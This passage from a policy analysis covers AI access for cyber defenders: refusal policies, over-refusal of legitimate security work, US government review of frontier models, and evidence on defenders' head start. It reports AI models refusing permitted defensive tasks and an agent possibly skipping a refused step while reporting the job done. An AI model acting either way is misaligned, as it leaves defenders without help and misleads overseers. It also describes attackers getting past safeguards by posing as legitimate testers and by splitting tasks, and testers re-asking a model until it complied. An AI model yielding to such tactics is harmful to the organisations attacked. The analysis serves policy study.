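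Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* starts from the view that every refusal policy will block some defenders and help some attackers. It sets out five responses: allow, allow and monitor, allow after verification, refuse and monitor, or refuse. A provider would choose based on how harmful the request looks, how much expertise it involves, the user's history and the timing. For example, Irregular suggests that a provider might refuse to write an exploit for a newly published flaw but allow one for an old flaw that most systems should have patched. Refusing would protect organisations that haven't installed the fix yet. But the day a flaw is published is also when the hospital's tester most needs to know whether the hospital is exposed.

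The two proposals differ most over what to do with an unverified person. Wybitul would refuse ambiguous requests by default. Irregular suggests that a provider can grant provisional access and judge the user by what happens next. The better choice depends on how much damage one answer could do before anyone reviews it. If the student wants an explanation of a well-known flaw, provisional access seems reasonable. A working exploit for a website that patients are using is much more dangerous, so it makes sense to verify the student first.

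### A successful impostor and a refused victim

Attackers have already posed as defenders to misuse an AI system. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Its operators told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive tests. They also split the operation into tasks that each looked ordinary.

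Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The sustained activity was eventually detected, and Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Reviewing behaviour worked, but only once the campaign was under way. Asking for proof of employment earlier might have exposed this cover story, though a state could set up a real company and pass the check.

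In October 2026, an attacker got into an old system that OpenCode, which makes a popular programming tool, was shutting down. The attacker took AI keys belonging to 1.4% of the users of OpenCode's paid service, according to Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026). The exposure may have begun early on 17 October. Dax Raad, OpenCode's co-founder, said the attackers kept trying to get in for 48 hours, so his team had to keep its own AI agents running throughout.

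The models helped with the investigation at first but began to refuse when the team reached code that might be malicious, according to SBS's *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해*, which relays an Axios report. OpenCode got past the refusals when OpenAI admitted it to Daybreak Blue, the tier for defensive work. An opinion article in Mint adds that OpenCode had applied before the attack and that the approval happened to arrive during it.

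Meanwhile, someone was using the stolen keys to run up charges with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One user put his losses at $1,700. So AI companies served someone using stolen keys while their safeguards blocked the company investigating the theft. The models' refusals came after the theft, so they hindered the investigation but did not cause the breach.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had faced the same obstacle in July. After an intrusion, its staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says commercial providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead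 of the usual days. The company still said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

### How often safeguards block defenders

The most detailed measurement comes from Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. They collected 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live networks against professional attackers. Every request was therefore legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them overall, but the rate varied a lot by task:

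| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

The wording of requests mattered too. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They also refused students who said they had permission more often than those who didn't (21.8% versus 11.6%), perhaps because students mentioned permission mainly when asking for riskier things. To test this, Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of permission from refused requests, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, because a model may answer on a second attempt what it refused on the first. Still, it suggests that the claim itself made the models more likely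 to refuse.

Their suspicion has some justification, since the spies in 2025 made the same claim. But it means that a tester who tells the truth about her job may reduce her chance of getting help. She can at least rephrase a refused request. Campbell and colleagues warn that an AI agent working alone may skip the refused step and report that the job is done, leaving the network exposed.

These rates are a poor guide to current products. The study tested three models from 2024 and found refusal rates of 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3. It also counted vague, generic advice as a refusal. Wybitul cites a 2025 figure of about 0.5% for wrong refusals by Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but that covers queries of all kinds, most of them unrelated to security. Anthropic reported the 60% drop for Fable 5.2 without a starting rate, and the figure doesn't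 separate honest requests from malicious ones.

None of these numbers measures how often a current model blocks the hospital's tester. Providers could find out by running a fixed set of legitimate requests through each new model. They could then publish the share it refuses, alongside the share of harmful requests it answers. Campbell and colleagues recommend measuring both.

### An emergency line for organisations under attack

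Ordinary vetting is too slow for an organisation that needs help immediately. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how Claude blocked him in the middle of a task. Anthropic took a few days to approve his application. OpenCode got its approval during the attack only by luck.

In the Mint article, Yale law students Dagher and Xiao propose a "911 for AI cyberdefense" that would give American individuals and organisations under attack perhaps 72 hours of monitored access to top models without guardrails. The government would help to verify callers, mainly through CISA, which already knows many likely victims because nearly 7,800 critical infrastructure organisations use its free scanning service. CISA has also warned organisations more than 4,300 times since late 2022 that someone was attacking them, sometimes before they knew it.

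This would work best for an organisation that CISA already knows and has just warned. If the hospital uses the scanning service, CISA could confirm its identity quickly and might have its own evidence of the attack. CISA would find it much harder to verify a small software company or an individual at 3 a.m. The proposal offers nothing to a hospital in India or Brazil. Dagher and Xiao point to an American scheme that gives essential organisations priority for telephone and internet service. Organisations generally join that scheme before a disaster, and an emergency line for AI would probably need advance registration too.

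Dagher and Xiao rely on the criminal penalty for lying to a federal agency to deter impostors. That may discourage an American fraudster, but it would hardly worry a foreign intelligence service or a gang abroad. Criminals could also stage an attack on a company they own and then ask for help. Even a real victim poses a risk, because the intruder may already control the victim's accounts and could use the emergency access too. Ondrejka (2026) argues for better access for defenders in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* and declares a commercial interest, but concedes that stolen credentials and dishonest insiders would remain a danger.

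Access "without guardrails" therefore goes too far. With its safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra usually solved UK AISI's hardest range in under a day, so 72 hours would give an impostor time for several attacks. OpenCode was able to continue its investigation with Daybreak Blue, which still blocks most advanced attack work. A safer emergency line would allow malware analysis, log analysis and repairs on the victim's own systems, but still block attacks on anyone else. It would also issue new logins from a clean computer, in case the intruder had the old ones.

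Monitoring would help to catch abuse, but victims would lose some privacy. The records of a break-in can contain passwords, private messages and, in a hospital, information about patients. An AI company would receive them, and possibly a government agency. Dagher and Xiao do not specify who would do the monitoring, how long they would keep the records or whether investigators could use them for other purposes. A victim with something to hide from a regulator might not ask for help.

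Hugging Face avoided this problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers, so neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. The hospital's small security team would struggle to do that alone, but the security firm it hires could keep one ready for all its customers.

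## What say do governments have over who gets access?

AI companies still make most decisions about who may use their security models. But in June 2026, the US government asked them to share new models before release, barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch. Congress had not passed a law designed for any of these actions. Other governments, including close American allies, found that their access depended on the US government as well as the companies.

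### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models. Executive orders instruct federal agencies, and they cannot place new duties on companies unless an existing law gives the president that power.

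The scheme begins with a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA lead the work and must set a threshold. Models above it are called "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House.

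A company can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If it would be, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before any "other trusted partners" receive the model. The company and the government choose those partners together. The aim is partly to protect critical infrastructure. For example, a power company might get time to fix its systems before the model goes on sale.

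| Step | Who decides | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing cyber ability | Agencies led by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The content of the test, which is classified |
| Labelling a model as covered | The director of the NSA | The threshold |
| Giving the government early access | The company, which can decline | What happens if the government finds a problem |
| Choosing trusted partners | The company and the government together | The criteria, and who prevails if they disagree |
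| Releasing the model to everyone | The company | How long the partners' head start lasts |

The 30-day period comes before the partners get access, so a company that follows the order's sequence could wait much longer than 30 days before selling to the public. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the period as 30 days before general release. It adds that, after lobbying, the government reportedly cut the period from 90 days.

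Trump also specified that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. But that denial applies only to that section and does not limit what the government may do under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic.

Under a standard clause near the end, the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court against the United States. A security firm that fails to become a trusted partner therefore cannot sue on the basis of the order, although it might have a claim under another law.

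Government testing before release was not new. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, access to major models before and after release. The order added a secret threshold, gave an intelligence agency a leading role, and gave the government a say in who gets the model next.

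The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, also warns that a major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the important risks. It adds that if federal agencies gather sensitive details about the strongest models in one place, they give foreign spies an attractive target.

Another part of the order is meant to widen access. Trump told CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". However, the order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service finds it unclear how agencies would pay for the expanded services.

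### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August the White House announced that they had met the deadline, but it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions who said the White House did not plan to release it.

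Some of the contents reached the press anyway. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described secure storage for the models, limits on which employees could use them during the 30-day review, and detailed logs of who had used them. These rules should make the models harder to steal or leak, but they do not show how officials decide which models to cover or which partners to admit. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, with no single office in charge, which could make it hard to tell who was responsible for a bad decision.

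It makes sense to keep the test itself secret, because a developer who knew the exact tasks could train a model to fail them and so avoid the label. This reasoning does not apply to the eligibility rules, because an attacker learns little from reading that water companies may apply for access. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a workable compromise in which officials keep the detailed tests classified but publish a rough measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

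Secrecy also gives an advantage to companies that attended the August meetings, because they can plan their next releases around the rules while rivals that were not invited have to guess. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. Developers of open-weight models have a particular reason to want to know the rules, since they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

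The partner list has caused the most confusion. In August, Axios found it unclear which companies would qualify, or whether any foreign governments could. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, which is easy to believe given how hard organisations had lobbied Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

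The White House had not published the framework when CBS News asked about it on 10 September, or by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the main uncertainties, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with other governments. The White House does not appear to have released it since.

The administration has been more open about other measures. Its AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. On 3 December, administration officials met the companies that had signed a separate accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the companies set for hiring outside auditors and introducing internal controls. Those commitments cover how companies supervise their models, not how a hospital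 or a security firm can become a trusted partner.

### The export order against Anthropic

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and barred foreign nationals from using them. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to other countries, but American rules can also treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

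Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the company did so to avoid difficulties in complying with the order. Those difficulties might have included checking users' nationality. An American bank, for example, might have hundreds of engineers from other countries using the model through its account, and Anthropic could not have learned which of them were American by checking the bank's identity. Fable 5 was open to anyone, so Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of any member of the public who used it.

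RUSI reports two grounds for the order. The first was a concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. That phrase comes from American export law and could describe almost any frontier model, so it does not explain why the government acted against these two. The second was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, which adversaries might have been able to exploit. Anthropic and the government disagreed about the jailbreak.

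A serious jailbreak would have been a good reason to restrict Fable 5, because its safeguards made it suitable for the public. But American criminals could have used the jailbreak too, so banning foreigners would have been a poor remedy. The jailbreak was also a weaker reason to restrict Mythos 5, whose vetted users were already allowed to use it with fewer safeguards. The government may have had classified evidence that would explain its choice, but outsiders cannot check that.

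On 26 June the administration announced that it would partly lift the ban on Anthropic's most advanced model, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval. According to PYMNTS, Fable 5, the version with stricter safeguards, stayed blocked, and the administration had not explained why. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it.

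Chatham House treats the episode as part of a shift towards "ad hoc government control". Five Democratic senators raised similar worries in a letter to senior officials on 3 August, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane. They asked which standards determine whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.

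### Does a voluntary scheme amount to licensing?

While the ban was in force, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. The government asked it to start with a small group of users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI went ahead with the limited launch on 26 June. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

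Accounts differ on who chose the early users. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis firm RANE, says the federal government vetted them, and PYMNTS reported that the administration would decide who got access at first. OpenAI's announcement was vaguer, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This could mean that officials approved each partner or only that they received a list. By mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described a transfer of power over access from the companies to the government.

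The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that this amounts to licensing. Adam Conner, who also wrote the October list of open questions, accepts that no single step created a licence. But he argues that together the steps let the president set the standards for a model, choose its first users and decide when the public may have it. Another company would find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

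Conner, who works for a liberal think tank and strongly distrusts this administration, worries about favouritism. In one of his hypothetical examples, officials secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. In another, the president holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family has invested in. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

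The administration says companies remain free to decline. According to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, the administration presents the framework as a way to keep American AI in the lead while dealing with the danger to computer systems. The order's denial of licensing powers supports the claim that companies can decline. So does an analysis by Just Security, a law and policy journal, which points out that a compulsory permit scheme would need a statute behind it and that the order does not invoke one. The courts would quickly block such a scheme if it lacked plausible statutory backing.

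That is a good legal answer, but it does not address Conner's practical point. The government used export law to take Anthropic's models off the market in June and did not need a permit scheme. A company deciding whether to accept a 30-day review has to consider what officials could do under all their powers, despite the order's assurance about one of them.

The evidence that OpenAI gave way out of fear is weaker. According to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models, so part of its cooperation cannot have been a reaction to the ban. OpenAI might also have expected to benefit from good relations with the government, a large potential customer. Still, it evidently would have preferred to launch as planned. Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news", and the company said this kind of process should not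 become the long-term default.

"Licensing in practice" seems to fit the release of GPT-5.6, since the public got the model only after the government agreed. It is less clear whether the phrase fits the system in December, because OpenAI and Anthropic have released several models since August and outsiders cannot tell which ones were reviewed, what the government asked for, or whether it ever objected.

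In some ways, an informal system like this is worse for a company than formal licensing. A licence applicant normally knows what to submit, how long the decision should take and where to appeal, whereas OpenAI had only a request and a date that depended on further talks. But an informal system is faster for the government and sometimes for the company, as the GPT-5.6 restriction ended in under two weeks.

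### The case for a statute

Conner wants Congress to replace the current arrangement with a law that would let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model. The government would have to disclose the restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it. He wants these protections to apply whichever legal power the government uses. Otherwise, officials could avoid the new law by relying on export controls again.

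Published criteria would help not only the developers. The hospital's security firm could find out whether it was eligible to be a trusted partner, and a refused applicant could point to the rule it thought officials had misapplied. Tech Policy Press uses a similar test, asking whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could find out how the process works. At present, the public cannot even find out what makes a model covered.

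Congress has several proposals before it. Conner mentions the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. Another bill would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. The Congressional Research Service describes the underlying choice as whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or to require testing of some models before release.

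A statute has drawbacks too. Congress usually moves slowly, and cyber abilities are improving so quickly that a threshold written into law in 2026 could be out of date within a year. Lawmakers could have an agency update the threshold. They would find it harder to limit how officials use a permanent power to restrict models, and a future president might use it more often than this one has.

Secret evidence need not prevent courts from reviewing restrictions on access, because American judges already examine classified material in private in some national security cases. In an emergency, the government could also act first and justify itself afterwards. If a restriction lapsed unless officials renewed it with written reasons, the government could still have issued the June order, and Anthropic would have had a forum to argue about the jailbreak.

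Most of these proposals would protect the companies that make models more than the organisations that want to use them. If the government and OpenAI agreed to leave a water company off an early-access list, neither would have any reason to appeal. A law would need to give organisations seeking access their own right to be told the reasons for a decision and to have it reviewed, even if the review were only a quick one by an official who had not made the original decision.

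### Britain's dispute over testing

Britain has no major AI developer of its own, but UK AISI has built a strong record by testing models developed in other countries. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that UK AISI has no legal power to demand access to these models and relies on the companies' goodwill. During 2026 it became clear that UK AISI also depended on the goodwill of the US government.

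An early warning came with the June export order, when Britain received no special treatment despite being a close ally. Downing Street spent a weekend asking for an exemption, but a source said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that American officials expected any relaxation to apply worldwide.

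On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that British officials cited by the Financial Times saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

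Later that month, Politico reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American testers had finished with them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of this request or for its own reasons.

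Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official's explanation for the American request. The official said the White House wanted to review models and secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners abroad, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". The request fits the executive order, in which the US government goes first. It is harder to reconcile with UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra before that model's release, unless the American review was already over.

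A short delay would have done Britain little harm if UK AISI still received the models before the public did. If it received them only afterwards, the companies could not have used its findings to fix problems before launch. That would have hurt Americans too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and a second team of skilled testers may well notice something the first one missed.

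The US government soon changed its mind. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that companies could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the next day that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

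Britain obtained this agreement through diplomacy, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that it binds anyone. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When a reporter asked whether the agreement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was still confident that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models.

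### NATO, ENISA and the European Union's powers

Other allied bodies have had uneven access. Ten days after Anthropic reportedly admitted NATO and ENISA to Project Glasswing, the export order barred foreign nationals from the new Mythos model. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had launched the next version, which it had not given to anyone outside the United States.

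ENISA advises governments across the EU, so a delay in its access may affect many defenders who never apply to Anthropic. ENISA's place in OpenAI's programme reduces the problem somewhat, but the agency still depends on American companies and the American government to keep its access open.

The EU has much stronger legal powers than Britain over companies that sell AI models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and can require access to the model to evaluate it. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine companies that do not comply.

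These powers help keep dangerous models out of Europe, but they do little to bring in useful ones. The AI Act does not oblige a company to sell to European defenders or to let ENISA test a model first. The Act's duties for models on the European market generally do not apply to a model offered only to American organisations. European competition law can occasionally force a dominant company to supply others, but such cases are hard to win and can take years.

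More pressure from the EU could even backfire, because a company that expects a long investigation may launch its strongest model in Europe last, or not at all. And if the US government bans the export of a model, an American company cannot lawfully supply it to the EU, even if the EU wants it. The EU's influence probably comes more from being a large market that these companies do not want to lose than from any specific power over access.

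### Depending on a supplier abroad

Suppose the hospital is in Lyon and its security firm uses Mythos 5. On the night of 12 June, the firm loses access to the model, as does a similar firm in Ohio. Two weeks later, the Ohio firm might get it back, because the US government is allowing Anthropic to restore access to selected American organisations. The Lyon firm has to wait, even if it has broken no rules and Anthropic fully trusts it.

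The usual protection against losing a supplier is to have a second one. This works well if Anthropic suspends one customer's account or has a technical failure. It works less well against government action if the second supplier is OpenAI, since the administration intervened with both companies within two weeks in June. European defenders who want to be independent of the US government need a supplier that it cannot instruct.

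They could run an open-weight model on their own computers, where nobody could switch it off remotely. But such models are some months behind the most advanced ones, and someone has to maintain them. The model that Hugging Face used after its break-in was Chinese, and some hospitals and health ministries may not accept a Chinese model for sensitive work.

Governments could pay to develop strong models at home, and The Next Web said Britain's failure to get an exemption strengthened the case for doing so. That would take years and a lot of money. In the meantime, a health ministry could test which open-weight models are good enough to read logs and examine malware, then run one as a backup for all its hospitals.

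The hospital should also ask its security firm what would happen if the main model became unavailable. The contract could require the firm to have a fallback ready and to tell the hospital at once which protections had been lost. The contract could not usefully require the firm to keep supplying a model that the US government had banned. HSF Kramer noted in July that the standards and procedures for the American framework were not public. Until they are, neither the hospital nor the firm can estimate how likely they are to lose the model.

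## Does holding back the strongest models help defenders?

The hospital in Lyon would pay a price for restrictions on Mythos 5. AI companies and governments accept such costs mainly because they expect a head start, in which defenders use a strong model to fix the worst flaws before attackers have anything as good. That argument rests on four premises:

1. Attackers have to wait some months for an equally good model.
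2. The defenders with access find the flaws that attackers would have used.
3. Developers repair those flaws, and users install the repairs, before the wait is over.
4. The restriction holds, so neither the model nor its findings reach attackers early.

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which all benefit when people think their models are powerful. Checks by outsiders therefore deserve more weight.

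### How long attackers have to wait

The best open-weight models show roughly what attackers can use without any safeguards. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them with older closed models. On 70 short security tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. That gives a lag of four to seven months. UK AISI is less confident in the seven-month figure because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

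The open models were also cheaper, with a full-length attempt at a range costing about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for either version of Opus. DeepSeek's model refused a few of the short tasks, so the testers asked again until it complied.

UK AISI warned that these results cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the lag had stayed the same, an open model as good as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November. Whether one did depends on the skill. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, stresses that finding a flaw and building an exploit are separate abilities.

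Open models seem to have nearly caught up at finding flaws. Z.ai says that its newer GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. But GLM-5.3 trailed by 54.4% to 78.0% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. The journalists Baptista and Chen note that nobody has independently verified these figures. However, UK AISI and its American counterpart found a similar weakness in Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on attack tasks, although its safeguards did nothing to block them.

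So a restriction probably delays attackers more in building exploits than in finding flaws. They may not even need an open model to find some flaws. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Forescout used Claude models already on general sale. Its tool found 99 confirmed flaws in ten pieces of networking software, 66 of them previously unknown, for at most $2,300 in model costs. The tool missed 49 of the 82 known flaws Forescout used as a comparison, but an attacker may need only one flaw. A beginner would probably have done worse, since Forescout used years of its own research to tell the tool what to look for.

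### What the defenders found

Anthropic said in June that its first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Outsiders can't check the total because some of the flaws remain unpublished, but public reports did rise sharply. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious flaws reported by 21 organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026).

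Anthropic also scans open-source software and publishes a ledger of the results, which Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has been checking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives his count for early November. Anthropic claimed 37,966 candidate flaws and had listed 7,349 of them in the ledger. After Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn entries, 5,276 were left. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are real, but Garrity questions how it treats the entries he removed.

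Maintainers have had very different experiences. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and he had confirmed six as low severity. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports about radare2, a reverse-engineering tool, and spotting no false positives. He had already fixed everything he found with OpenAI's models.

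The best outside check on accuracy comes from ENISA and CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's institutions. They used several frontier models to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them, or about 84, according to OpenAI (2026), whose models were among those tested. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many of the unassessed findings were real. ENISA also found four flaws in software used across EU institutions, all of which now have fixes. The worst let an attacker reuse an old account-recovery link to take over someone's account, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*.

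Attackers may not bother to exploit a flaw even if it is real. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that reports of flaws rose steeply in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers exploited did not grow year over year. The podcast's hosts see this as a sign of hype, but a successful head start for defenders could produce the same numbers, because attackers would struggle to exploit flaws that Anthropic and the maintainers have kept confidential.

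### From a report to a repair

Only 217 of the 5,276 valid entries in Anthropic's ledger, about 4%, were marked as fixed. Another 4,866 were with maintainers, and Anthropic had not yet reported the remaining 193. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 findings but marked only 15 as fixed.

The ledger probably undercounts repairs. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found 27 fixes listed in June, when Anthropic was already citing 88 published advisories. The ledger also excludes much of the work that Glasswing partners do on their own products. On 21 April, for example, Mozilla released a version of Firefox with 271 fixes for flaws found with Mythos. But pancake, who maintains radare2 mostly alone as a hobby, estimates that those fixes took more than 100 developers about two months.

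Checking the findings is slow too. In October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate findings. It has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk, leaving them to do the checking. GitHub and Microsoft did more of the checking themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

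Even a finished patch protects only the people who install it. ENISA surveyed companies that manage IT systems for others and found that 45% took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026).

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a free programming language, runs about 70% of websites. If it ran out of memory while building a piece of data, it jumped straight to its clean-up code, which treated the half-built data as complete. An attacker could exploit this with a carefully constructed web request and run commands on the server without a password. Security researchers nicknamed the two resulting flaws PHP2Shell.

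PHP's maintainers had known about the weakness since 2024 and debated how to fix it without breaking other people's add-ons, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. The foundation called the delay a "structural failure", according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026).

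Calif, a small American security company with early access to OpenAI's models, found the flaws in a few days with GPT-5.6 Sol, then used an unreleased model to work out how to exploit them. DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites* reports that Wiz, a security company owned by Google, also found the flaws independently. OpenAI says it spent two months helping maintainers, security companies and governments prepare before the Foundation released patches on 21 October. Sol was already on general release by then, so an attacker who got past its safeguards might have found the flaws too.

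How quickly websites got the PHP2Shell patch depended mostly on who was responsible for installing it. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) tracked 87,865 sites that still lacked a fixed version on 22 October. Two days after the release, 96% of the sites whose hosting company updates PHP for them had a fixed version, compared with 13% of those on cloud servers that owners update themselves. The share on those cloud servers reached only 23% after two weeks.

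Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that after about a week, the security company Censys counted 32.5 million PHP services on vulnerable versions across the internet. About 24 million services were running PHP 8.1 or older. According to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*, the developers had issued no ready-made update for those versions, and for some of them had published only source code that administrators had to build in by hand. The Censys count is probably too high, because some Linux suppliers fix PHP without changing its version number. But Censys could not count the more than half of all PHP services that hide their version.

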